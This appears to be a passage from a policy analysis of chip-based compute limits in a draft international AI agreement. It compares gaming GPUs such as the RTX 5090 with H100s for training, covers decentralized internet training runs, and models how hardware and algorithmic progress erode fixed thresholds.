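Accumulation is the second half of the multiply-accumulate step, when the chip adds each product to a running total. One total can collect thousands of products, so it needs more precision than the numbers that go into it. A 16-bit floating-point number has only 11 significant binary digits, so above 2,048 it can represent only even numbers. Because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, a program that adds 1 five thousand times in this format ends up with 2,048. A 32-bit total doesn't get stuck until about 16.8 million. The errors are usually smaller in practice because real products vary in size and sign, but developers normally train with 32-bit totals.

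On NVIDIA's gaming cards, that choice halves the speed:

| Numbers multiplied | Running total | RTX 4090 (TFLOP/s) | RTX 5090 (TFLOP/s) | H100 (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (FP16) | 16-bit | 330.3 | 419 | 990 |
| 16-bit (FP16 or BF16) | 32-bit | 165.2 | 209.5 | 990 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 16-bit | 660.6 | 838 | 1,980 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 32-bit | 330.3 | 419 | 1,980 |
| 4-bit (FP4) | 32-bit | none | 1,676 | none |

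BF16 is a 16-bit format with a wider range than FP16, and developers often prefer it for training. NVIDIA lists only the slower speed for BF16, but TPP is based on the faster modes.

NVIDIA has published two figures for the RTX 4090's 8-bit speed with a 32-bit total. Its paper on the RTX 40 series gives the full 660.6, while its later paper on the RTX 50 series gives 330.3. The later figure is probably right, since it follows the same pattern as the 16-bit speeds. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), a paper on software for training language models on gaming cards, also uses the lower figure in its calculations.

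In *Puro-2B*, which describes a language model trained on RTX 5090s, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that the H100's nominal 32-bit total has only about 22 bits of effective precision in 8-bit arithmetic. They also call the gaming cards' half rate an artificial limit. NVIDIA's L40S supports that, because it uses the same silicon design as the RTX 4090 but runs at full speed with 32-bit totals.

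The half rate doesn't apply to the RTX 5090's 4-bit mode. If developers learn to train in 4-bit arithmetic, the 38 cards will peak at about 63,700 TFLOP/s. Sixteen H100s will stay at 31,680, about half as much, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode.

### Memory

The two sets have nearly the same total memory, but each RTX 5090 has only 32 GB, compared with 80 GB on each H100. When training a model with 7 billion parameters, the weights and gradients (the corrections that training computes for each weight) each take 2 bytes per parameter in a 16-bit format. The usual training method also stores two running averages for every parameter, which take another 8 bytes in a 32-bit format. The total is 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB, before counting the intermediate results of the computation. Training therefore requires at least two H100s or three RTX 5090s.

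Developers can get around this by keeping most of the data in the computer's ordinary memory and moving it to the card when needed. They can also discard intermediate results and recompute them later. Schultheis and Alistarh used both methods to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 GB. The card processed 1,400 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at 70% utilization, and the computer needed about 54 GB of ordinary memory. On one RTX 4090, utilization was 61% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 55% for one with 14 billion.

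Other software takes the same approach further. *MegaTrain* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on one RTX 3090 with 24 GB of memory. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) tests full training of models with up to 32 billion parameters on two eight-chip servers, one with RTX 4090s and the other with A800s, a version of NVIDIA's A100 for China with slower links between chips. Small card memory therefore slows training more than it prevents it, at least for models of this size.

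Each RTX 5090 has about half the memory bandwidth of an H100, but 38 of them together have 27% more than 16 H100s. The extra bandwidth helps with the parts of training that do little arithmetic per number read from memory, and helps even more with running a finished model.

### Links between the cards

When many chips train one model, each usually works on different text, and the chips then combine their gradients before the next step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradients take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. In the standard method, the chips pass pieces of the gradients around a ring, first to add them up and then to distribute the result. Each chip sends almost twice the size of the full set of gradients, or about 27 GB with 16 to 38 chips.

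Dividing 27 GB by the speed of a link in one direction gives the time for one exchange. The measured speeds come from Luo and colleagues' servers:

| Link | Speed in one direction (GB/s) | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink between H100s | 450 | 0.06 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0, theoretical | 64 | 0.4 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0, measured, 8 cards in one server, modified driver | 27.3 | 1.0 second |
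| The same server with direct transfers between cards disabled | 14.8 | 1.8 seconds |
| Three servers with 24 cards and a 400 Gbit/s network, modified software | 19.9 | 1.4 seconds |
| The same servers without direct access to the network | 8.9 | 3.0 seconds |
| 25 Gbit/s network | 3.1 | 8.6 seconds |

NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between data-center chips, and PCIe is the ordinary expansion slot of a PC. In a standard H100 server, NVLink connects only the eight chips inside. Sixteen H100s therefore span two servers, and exchanging data between them adds about 0.3 seconds on a 400 Gbit/s network.

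How much these times matter depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. With 500,000 tokens per step, as in Schultheis and Alistarh's tests, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP per step. The 38 cards would take about 2.3 seconds at the speed Luo and colleagues measured. Even the 1.4-second exchange is a serious delay in that case, and an exchange over a 25 Gbit/s network would take almost four times as long as the computation. With the 6.3 million tokens per step that Luo and colleagues used, the computation takes 29 seconds, so the 1.4-second exchange adds at most 5%, and the slow network 30%. Good software reduces these delays by sending some gradients while the cards compute others.

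Very large models pose a bigger problem because their individual layers have to be split across several chips, which then exchange data within every layer, many times per step. Luo and colleagues avoided splitting layers because the links between their cards were too slow. They instead gave each card a group of complete layers, so the cards passed data only between groups, which works well for a small model.

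Data-center chips can have slow links too. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a cluster at Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, with two H100s and only a 25 Gbit/s connection per server. The laboratory used 256 of these chips to train a model with 350 million parameters, whose gradients are a twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter model's.

### A language model trained on RTX 5090s

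Luo and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch. They used 24 RTX 5090s for the first 439 billion tokens and 96 for the remaining 960 billion. In their tests, the model performed better than Qwen2-1.5B and somewhat worse than Qwen2.5-1.5B, two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

With 24 cards, each card sustained 238 TFLOP/s, or 73% of its theoretical peak. That peak is 327 TFLOP/s for the mix of arithmetic used, which was about 72% 8-bit and the rest 16-bit, with totals kept in 32 bits. With 96 cards, the speed fell to 192 TFLOP/s per card, or 59% of the peak, mostly because exchanging gradients took up more of each step.

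These measurements allow a more realistic comparison of the two sets. The H100 row uses the assumption behind the draft agreement, 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization:

| Hardware | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, assumed | 15,840 | 7.3 days |
| 38 RTX 5090s, at the speed measured with 24 cards | 9,040 | 12.8 days |
| 38 RTX 5090s, at the speed measured with 96 cards | 7,300 | 15.9 days |

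The gaming cards reach 46–57% of the H100s' speed. Well-tuned H100s might exceed 50% utilization, and Luo and colleagues assume 70% when they estimate the cost of other developers' training runs. At 70% utilization, and with the same mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, the gaming cards reach 42–52% of the H100s' speed.

Matching the 16 H100s in the table would take 67 to 83 RTX 5090s. Their owner would be far over the 16-H100 line.

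A set of cards below the limit can still complete a training run that would require approval under the draft agreement. Multiplying the card-hours by the measured speeds gives about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP for Luo and colleagues' whole run, which is enough to require approval. Their first 24 cards have a combined TPP of only 63% of the limit. If they had continued with those cards alone, they could have finished the run in about 34 days.

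The run cost about $6,900 for 22,514 card-hours at $0.31 each. That figure excludes data preparation, experiments, failed runs, storage and networking. Luo and colleagues list the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, at $4.00 an hour. At 70% utilization, the same run would have taken about 4,300 card-hours on H200s and cost about $17,000.

The comparison somewhat favors the gaming cards, because the H200 price is what a rental company charges, while the RTX 5090 price is the researchers' own estimate, based on hardware and electricity costs spread over five years. They report that some private providers charge similar rates.

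### Other measured comparisons

No available test compares RTX 5090s with H100s on the same training task, but several papers compare older gaming cards with other professional hardware.

Schultheis and Alistarh trained models on four RTX 4090s and on four L40S cards. The L40S has an 11% higher TPP and no half-rate limit, so on paper it should be more than twice as fast. For a 14-billion-parameter model in 8-bit arithmetic, the L40S cards processed 10,000 tokens per second and the RTX 4090s 7,800. The gap seems to be small mainly because the L40S cards hit power or temperature limits. In a test with a single large multiplication, an L40S reached only three-quarters of its advertised speed.

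The software made a larger difference than the choice of card. Recent gaming cards can't send data directly to each other under NVIDIA's normal driver, so the data passes through the computer's main memory. With NVIDIA's standard communication software, the four RTX 4090s processed 4,300 tokens per second on the same model. Schultheis and Alistarh's method raised this to 7,800. On the L40S cards, which can communicate directly, the method increased speed by only 4%.

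*MegaTrain* isolates the effect of accumulation better because it compares the RTX 3090 with the RTX A6000, a workstation card that uses the same chip design but accumulates at full rate. The RTX 3090 reached 30.2 TFLOP/s, 53% of the RTX A6000's 56.8, although their TPPs differ by less than 10%. The RTX 3090 also has half the memory, which probably explains part of the gap. An A100 reached 128 TFLOP/s, but on a smaller model.

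A gaming card can also outperform a data-center card. *Asuka-FM* (2026) trained an image generator on a single RTX 4090 in 149 hours for $49. The same training step took 308 milliseconds on the RTX 4090 and 608 on an A40, a previous-generation data-center card. The task needed only about 15 GB of memory, so most of the A40's 48 GB went unused, and with a single card, there were no links between cards to slow training. The RTX 4090 also has 45% more memory bandwidth than the A40.

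The next table compares the measured speeds with what TPP alone would predict. The discount is the percentage by which one would have to reduce the gaming card's TPP to match the measurement:

| Gaming cards | Compared with | Relative speed by TPP | Relative speed in training | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 RTX 5090s | 16 H100s at an assumed 50% utilization | 1.01 | 0.46–0.57 | 43–54% |
| RTX 3090 | A100, on a smaller model | 0.46 | 0.24 | 48% |
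| RTX 3090 | RTX A6000 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 42% |
| 4 RTX 4090s | 4 L40S, 7-billion model, 16-bit | 0.90 | 0.68 | 24% |
| 4 RTX 4090s | 4 L40S, 14-billion model, 8-bit | 0.90 | 0.78 | 14% |
| RTX 4090 | A40, image model | 2.21 | 1.97 | 11% |

The results in the last three rows reflect the L40S and the A40 as much as the gaming cards. Both ran well below their rated speeds, and someone with a free choice would not buy either to train a large model. The first three rows are more relevant to a limit defined in H100s.

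A discount for gaming cards shouldn't automatically extend to other consumer hardware. Schultheis and Alistarh also tested NVIDIA's DGX Spark, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 2,400 tokens per second, 56% of the RTX 4090's speed, with about 38% of its TPP. Their utilization figures imply that the machine does 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals at or near its full rate.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, estimates that data-center chips would be about three times as fast as consumer cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. These ratios compare single chips, and differences in TPP account for much of the gap. An H100 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090 and 2.4 times that of an RTX 5090.

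### Power and price

The 38 cards use almost twice as much power as the 16 H100s and take longer to do the same work. At full rated power, reaching 10^22 FLOP takes about 6,700 kilowatt-hours on the gaming cards and 2,000 on the H100s. The difference costs several hundred dollars at ordinary electricity prices, which is very little compared with the price of the hardware.

At the launch price of $1,999, the 67 to 83 RTX 5090s that match 16 H100s cost $134,000 to $166,000, compared with $400,000 to $480,000 for the H100s. At $3,890, the May 2026 price of one premium version, they cost $261,000 to $323,000. The gaming cards also need more servers, which reduces their advantage further. Still, someone with a fixed budget may well get more training from gaming cards if the AI model is small enough.

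### Licence terms, drivers and cooling

NVIDIA's licence for its consumer drivers prohibits using the cards in data centers, according to IAPS, which limits the owner's access to support and warranty service. Luo and colleagues add that, because of the licence, no large public service rents out RTX 5090s, so they had to estimate the hourly price themselves. The licence is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to buy cards openly and rent them to others, but it would do little to deter someone who was already breaking an international treaty.

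NVIDIA also restricts gaming cards through software. Its driver disables direct transfers between cards in the same server, and Luo and colleagues turned them back on with a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source driver. This raised the speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second in one direction and cut the delay from 14.3 microseconds to 0.4. A second restriction stops gaming cards from sending data straight to the network. Luo and colleagues removed this with a small change to another part of the driver, but say the licence prevents them from publishing the details.

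A rule that rated gaming cards as less capable because they communicate slowly would therefore rely partly on a restriction that a skilled owner can remove. The physical limit of the PCIe slot would remain, and none of these researchers got around the halved speed of calculations that keep their totals in 32 bits.

Size and cooling are practical problems when gaming cards are used in servers. NVIDIA's own version of the RTX 5090 takes up two expansion slots and has a cooler designed for a PC case. Eight of them in one server produce 4.6 kilowatts of heat. Luo and colleagues nevertheless ran servers like this for more than two weeks. IAPS cites reports of Chinese workshops that rebuild gaming cards with more memory or to fit servers, and considers the remaining technical problems manageable with substantial engineering work.

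### How large the discount should be

A score based on how fast chips train language models in one room would rate gaming cards about 40–60% below their TPP. Most of the difference comes from half-rate accumulation, and the rest depends on the model, the links between cards and the software. This discount would raise the number of RTX 5090s needed to exceed the 16-H100 line from 38 to between 64 and 95.

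With ordinary software, or a model too large for the cards' memory, the discount could reach 70%, which would make H100s at 50% utilization more than three times as fast as gaming cards of equal TPP. Schultheis and Alistarh's four RTX 4090s ran at only about 30% utilization with NVIDIA's standard communication software. But a regulator worried about secret training should assume that the people doing it have good software.

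The discount shrinks or disappears for several kinds of work:

- Training a small model that fits on one card, where links don't matter. The half rate still applies, but the data-center chip may be no better used.
- Running finished models, where memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck and the 38 cards have more of it than the 16 H100s. This holds only while the model fits on a single card. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that splitting a model across two cards made it only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast.
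- Training in 4-bit arithmetic, if it becomes practical. The RTX 5090 would then be worth more than its TPP suggests in comparison with an H100.

The 4-bit mode also makes the discount awkward to write into a rule. Amending the rule to count only arithmetic with a 32-bit running total would not lower the RTX 5090's score, because the card's 4-bit mode uses a 32-bit total at full speed and gives a TPP of 6,704 on its own. The rule would also have to exclude 4-bit arithmetic, which would lower the score to 3,352, and then include it again once developers started training with it.

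## Large numbers of consumer machines used together

The US level of 4,800 applies to each chip separately and does not limit how many gaming cards one buyer may collect. A government or a large company could buy the cards in bulk and install them in data centers. Volunteers can also train a model together over the internet using their own machines, and several groups have done this publicly.

### Stockpiles of gaming cards

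Erich Grunewald studied bulk buying for IAPS in about 2024, when GPT-5 was still OpenAI's next model. News reports suggested that Chinese resellers were already stockpiling gaming cards, and he thought it likely that Chinese organisations used some of them for small or medium-sized AI work. He then simulated how many high-end cards they could acquire by 2035:

| Scenario | How the buyers get the cards | The study's assessment |
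|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept modest to avoid provoking stricter controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chip making largely work and policy on gaming cards stays the same |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would react; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, with smuggling on top | About a third as many cards |

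A well-resourced effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. According to the study, that would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to complete a training run as large as the one forecast for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the frontier. The stockpile would probably have at most a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips that China makes itself.

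The main attraction of gaming cards is their price. The study put them at three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar of data-center chips. The RTX 5090 is still in that range. It offered five to six times the H100's TPP per dollar at its launch price, and about three times at the higher prices of May 2026.

The next table applies the study's question to the RTX 5090. It assumes the card runs at 30% of its 8-bit training speed, roughly what Schultheis and Alistarh's four RTX 4090s reached with NVIDIA's standard software. GPT-4's training run used on the order of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26.

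| RTX 5090s | H100-equivalents by TPP | Power, cards only | Launch price | Time for 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42,000 | 58 MW | $200 million | 18 days | 15 months |
| 300,000 | 127,000 | 173 MW | $600 million | 6 days | 5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 423,000 | 575 MW | $2 billion | 2 days | 46 days |

These times are probably too short. In Luo and colleagues' tests, speed per card fell by a fifth when they went from 24 cards to 96, and a stockpile would be a thousand times larger than that. Still, the cards would be well suited to GPT-4-scale runs, which are now far behind the frontier.

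Other developments since 2024 make a stockpile less attractive. The study forecast that data-center chips would have a fivefold lead in training speed in 2035. On paper, their lead is already larger, because NVIDIA's GB300 has about six times the dense 8-bit speed of the RTX 5090.

The study also argued that China's interest in gaming cards would depend on its own chips, which the study expected to be about as fast as high-end gaming cards. Huawei's Ascend 910C has nearly twice the RTX 5090's TPP. Even the lower forecast of its 2026 production, 300,000 chips, equals about 540,000 RTX 5090s in total TPP. The 850,000 H200s that the January 2026 rule might let China buy would equal another two million. But Chinese developers have had trouble training on Huawei's chips, and the H200 sales need approval from both governments.

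Some buyers evidently still want gaming cards. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s “Banned” RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China* describes RTX 5090s turning up in China despite the export rules. Wccftech expects buyers to use most of them for AI.

### What the study recommended

Grunewald advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-center chips and gaming cards for now. He knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around, though he wanted BIS to find one eventually. He recommended that BIS meanwhile track where the cards go and whether buyers use them for large AI workloads. He also recommended closing the notification route to companies on US restricted lists, to their close associates, and to any future card highly suitable for large AI workloads, and requiring exporters to check their customers before using the route.

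He also wanted Congress to make clear that BIS can and must restrict gaming cards if they threaten national security, and to approve the bureau's request for $223 million for fiscal 2025, up from $191 million. He wanted manufacturers to void the warranty and end support for gaming cards used in data centers in countries of concern, to be careful about which distributors they supply, and to look for ways to make gaming cards more distinct from data-center chips.

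The last of these has partly happened with the RTX 5090D V2, which lost far more speed in AI work than in games. If BIS did limit memory bandwidth as reported, it also came close to the recommendation on future cards, except that it acted through private letters.

### How training over the internet works

Home internet connections are far too slow for the usual way of training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging one full set of 32-bit gradients takes about eight days. The training run needs about 235,000 of these exchanges, so it would last around 5,000 years.

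Most public projects avoid this by giving each participant a complete copy of the model. Participants train their copies separately and then exchange a compressed summary of the changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run. Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes and then sent 64 out of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. A full 32-bit exchange would have needed 146 times as much data. Each compressed exchange took about 70 seconds over ordinary internet links, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

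The drawback is that every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 72 billion parameters takes 864 GB, or 27 times the memory of an RTX 5090, so in practice participants need servers full of data-center chips.

Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet, divides the model instead, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B this way. Without compression, each piece of text would produce 671 megabits of data at every handover, which would take more than three seconds to send on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The researchers cut the data by a factor of 100 by restricting the layers' output to a small set of directions stored on every machine in advance. To keep their copies similar, machines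 that hold the same layers average a random 5% of their parameters every 20 steps. This happens in the background, so no machine has to wait.

### The public runs

The totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B in this table are estimates, calculated as six operations per parameter for each token of training text:

| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Hardware | Kind of chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | Data center |
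| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network, 2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only | Almost certainly data center, given the model's size |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | Data center |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus 44 of the company's own | Mostly gaming and workstation cards |

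The three larger runs show what data centers, rather than home computers, can do over slow connections. Anyone could join Covenant-72B without approval, but each participant used eight B200s, enough to exceed the draft agreement's 16-H100 threshold on its own.

A large run doesn't guarantee a good model either. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Lidin and colleagues measured 67.1% for Covenant-72B, slightly better than the 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers in 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as random guessing on four-option questions.

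Prime Intellect's later models are harder to compare. INTELLECT-2 started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. More than 800 machines contributed. This kind of training suits scattered machines because most of the work is generating attempts, which they can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, generating attempts took four times as much computing power as updating the model. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting.

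### How much of Pluralis-8B ran on home computers?

Pluralis-8B is the best test of consumer hardware so far. It ran for 40 days in May and June 2026, and 330 outside machines took part at some point. Of these, 55% had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S data-center card.

Few of these machines were ordinary home PCs. A contributor needed at least 80 GB of main memory and a 200-megabit connection, and the median machine had 504 GB of memory, which is normal for a server but very unusual for a gaming PC. The share of gaming cards also fell during the run. By late June, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 together made up about 40% of the outside machines, and the L40S was the most common model at 35%.

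Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. It ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on 24 of its own machines, which provided 30% of the total 16-bit speed. Each provided about 504 TFLOP/s, which matches the RTX PRO 6000. Pluralis had 20 more machines working on the middle of the model, and if these were the same type, it supplied more than half of the total computing power.

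The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. About 26 H100s in a data center would have matched that rate, judging by the H100 benchmark that Avraham and colleagues use for comparison. In theory, the machines were as fast as 40 H100s, so they lost 37% of their efficiency by working over the internet. The loss was smaller than one might expect, given that contributors were constantly leaving and rejoining (669 arrivals and 607 departures over the run).

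The quality of the result is less certain. The model learned almost as well as one trained on a normal cluster, but the researchers used the same compression for both, so the comparison does not measure any harm from compression. They also stopped the comparison after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

### Could home computers ever train a frontier model?

In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider it unlikely that anyone will ever be able to use a large number of home computers to train a model that is very powerful compared with the best of its time. They give no calculation for this judgement, which they use to support concentrating regulation on data centers. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle prevents volunteers from training models over the internet. Pluralis has a commercial interest in that conclusion,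 but it has also done more than anyone else to test it.

The evidence on bandwidth favours Pluralis. Compressing the data sent between machines by a factor of 100 or more works in real runs. When different machines hold different layers, larger models also spend relatively less time on communication, because doubling a model's width doubles the data each layer passes on but quadruples the arithmetic. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible. Practical obstacles remain, and *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists unreliable networks, firewalls and incompatible software that no single operator controls.

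The other argument for optimism is that training over the internet is growing faster than frontier training. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect it to catch up this decade, because the projects would need far more computing power than they have now.

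The trend is also weak evidence about home computers, because its largest recent runs used data-center chips. Runs on consumer hardware have grown much more slowly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 volunteer project that used consumer hardware to finish in 22 days what would have taken eight V100s more than three months. That is the speed of about 33 V100s, or roughly four H100s. Five years later, Pluralis-8B matched 26 H100s, about seven times that speed. The comparison is rough, and Pluralis could have gone further, since it admitted only 60 outside machines at a time and 612 different clients tried to join. But even at ten times the speed, the run would have been tiny by frontier standards.

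Growth may have slowed for the data-center projects too. Covenant-72B took only about 1.7 times as much computation as Consilience. Epoch AI puts Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of a frontier data center. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B imply about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s with all 20 participants, which would make a frontier data center nearly 4,000 times as fast.

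The average machine in Pluralis-8B contributed about 85 TFLOP/s of useful work. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 680,000 home computers of that speed running day and night, compared with about 105 machines in the Pluralis-8B run. Frontier training runs have presumably grown since 2025.

Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, is a precedent for volunteering on a large scale. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI, that would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4 but 24 times smaller than the largest runs of 2025. Epoch AI's more optimistic comparison is Bitcoin, whose network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for a gigawatt data center that could do 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin participants earn money, and most of the network's computing power now comes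 from specialized machines in commercial facilities, so it is a poor guide to what people will do with their home computers.

Adding machines also has diminishing returns. Epoch AI cites experiments with the method that gives every participant a complete copy of the model. In those experiments, going from one participant to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. If that pattern held up to 10,000 participants, a run would need about six times as much computation for the same result. Pluralis similarly decided not to add machines to the last part of its model, even though that part was the bottleneck, because the extra copies would have drifted apart and slowed the learning.

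Aarne and Petrie are therefore probably right about the frontier, though the field is too young to be confident about "ever". The main reason is that anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can buy better hardware than a crowd of home computers, and a volunteer project would have to outgrow these well-funded developers.

Their claim is less reassuring for a rule with a fixed limit, because it concerns the gap to the best models, not the absolute size of a run. Pluralis-8B used three times the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft agreement would require approval. Ten times as many machines, working equally efficiently, would reach the agreement's ban at 10^24 FLOP in a little over four months. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centers are easy to detect. Spreading a run across many sites could therefore also help someone hide it, which is why MIRI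 added the April 2026 memory limit.

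## How a limit could be moved as hardware and algorithms improve

MIRI tightened the draft agreement's definition of a covered cluster within five months of publishing it, and technical progress will probably force more changes. As consumer hardware gets faster, a limit has to rise or it will eventually cover ordinary people's machines. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the computing power needed to train the same dangerous model. Moving the limit to address either problem makes the other worse.

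### Two curves

A limit works only while the hardware that ordinary people own stays below what dangerous work needs. Both quantities change over time, and a simple model can describe them in H100-equivalents, with t as the number of years since the limit took effect:

- Home curve: 1.7 × 2^(t/3.2). A strong home machine starts with four RTX 5090s, or 1.7 H100-equivalents, and doubles in speed every 3.2 years, close to the trend of NVIDIA's gaming flagships since 2018.
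- Danger curve: 16 ÷ g^t. The smallest set of chips that can do dangerous training in a practical time starts at the draft agreement's 16. The computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year.

A useful limit has to be above the performance of consumer hardware and below the performance needed for dangerous uses. Goodman and colleagues' 1995 test had the same two bounds, but the military applications they studied needed fixed amounts of computing. Here, the lower bound rises as consumer hardware improves, and the upper bound falls as algorithms improve.

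If algorithms don't improve, the home machine needs log₂(16 ÷ 1.7) = 3.23 doublings to reach 16. At 3.2 years each, that takes about ten years.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the danger curve falls to 16 ÷ 27, or about 0.6, within three years. A limit that is meant to allow no more effective training than it did at the start has to fall just as far. By then the home machine has 3.3 H100-equivalents, more than five times the limit. The curves cross much earlier:

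ln(16 ÷ 1.7) ÷ (ln 3 + ln 2 ÷ 3.2) = 2.24 ÷ 1.32 = 1.7 years

The curves cross mostly because algorithms improve. If consumer hardware stopped improving on the first day, they would still cross after 2.0 years, so the delay to NVIDIA's next gaming cards postpones the crossing very little. Halving the home curve to allow for gaming cards' poor training performance postpones it slightly more, by about half a year.

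The starting point of the danger curve matters more, and it is a judgement. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limits low, while the online commenter who wanted a higher limit started from the largest training runs of the time, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Completing a run of that size in two years would take about 8,000 H100s, so the table also shows a danger curve that starts at 8,000 H100s.

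| Yearly fall in computation needed | Where a limit of 16 must be after three years | Curves cross, starting from 16 | Curves cross, starting from 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10.3 years | 39 years |
| 1.2× | 9.3 | 5.6 years | 21 years |
| 2× | 2.0 | 2.5 years | 9.3 years |
| 3× | 0.6 | 1.7 years | 6.4 years |
| 10× | 0.016 | 0.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 20× | 0.002 | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
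| 60× | 0.00007 | 0.5 years | 2.0 years |

With tenfold progress, the limit after three years would be roughly the speed of the AI units in two of Apple's 2022 phones. Unless algorithmic progress is slow, a fixed limit would last only a few years longer even if it started 500 times higher.

### How fast algorithms improve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of algorithmic progress. One is how much less computation it takes over time to reach a given level of ability, and the other is how much more ability a given amount of computation produces. The danger curve uses the first measure.

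The threefold figure in the draft agreement comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the same rate with a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. It concludes that monitoring has to cover more computing power over time, or cover a lot from the start.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, quotes three estimates close to this rate, with halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three have different bases. Epoch AI measured the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year. The third estimate, about 3× a year, comes from the falling prices of open models, adjusted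 for cheaper hardware.

More recent estimates are much higher. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. For each level of ability, its author fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average of the lines weighted by the author's judgement.

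This is "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match what another developer has already achieved falls. That is arguably the right rate for a limit on small sets of chips, since their owners would mostly be following the leaders. In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter considered the result an overestimate but agreed that 3× is too low.

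Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in its newsletter, reviews the published estimates, which range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so some of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models. The author also admits that one of his own papers wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. A critic calculated that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

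| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| One comparison in Epoch AI's newsletter | 2–5× | GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training computation |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | Judgement, all stages of training |
| MIRI, past models | 16–60× | Record-low training computation, 2023–2025 |
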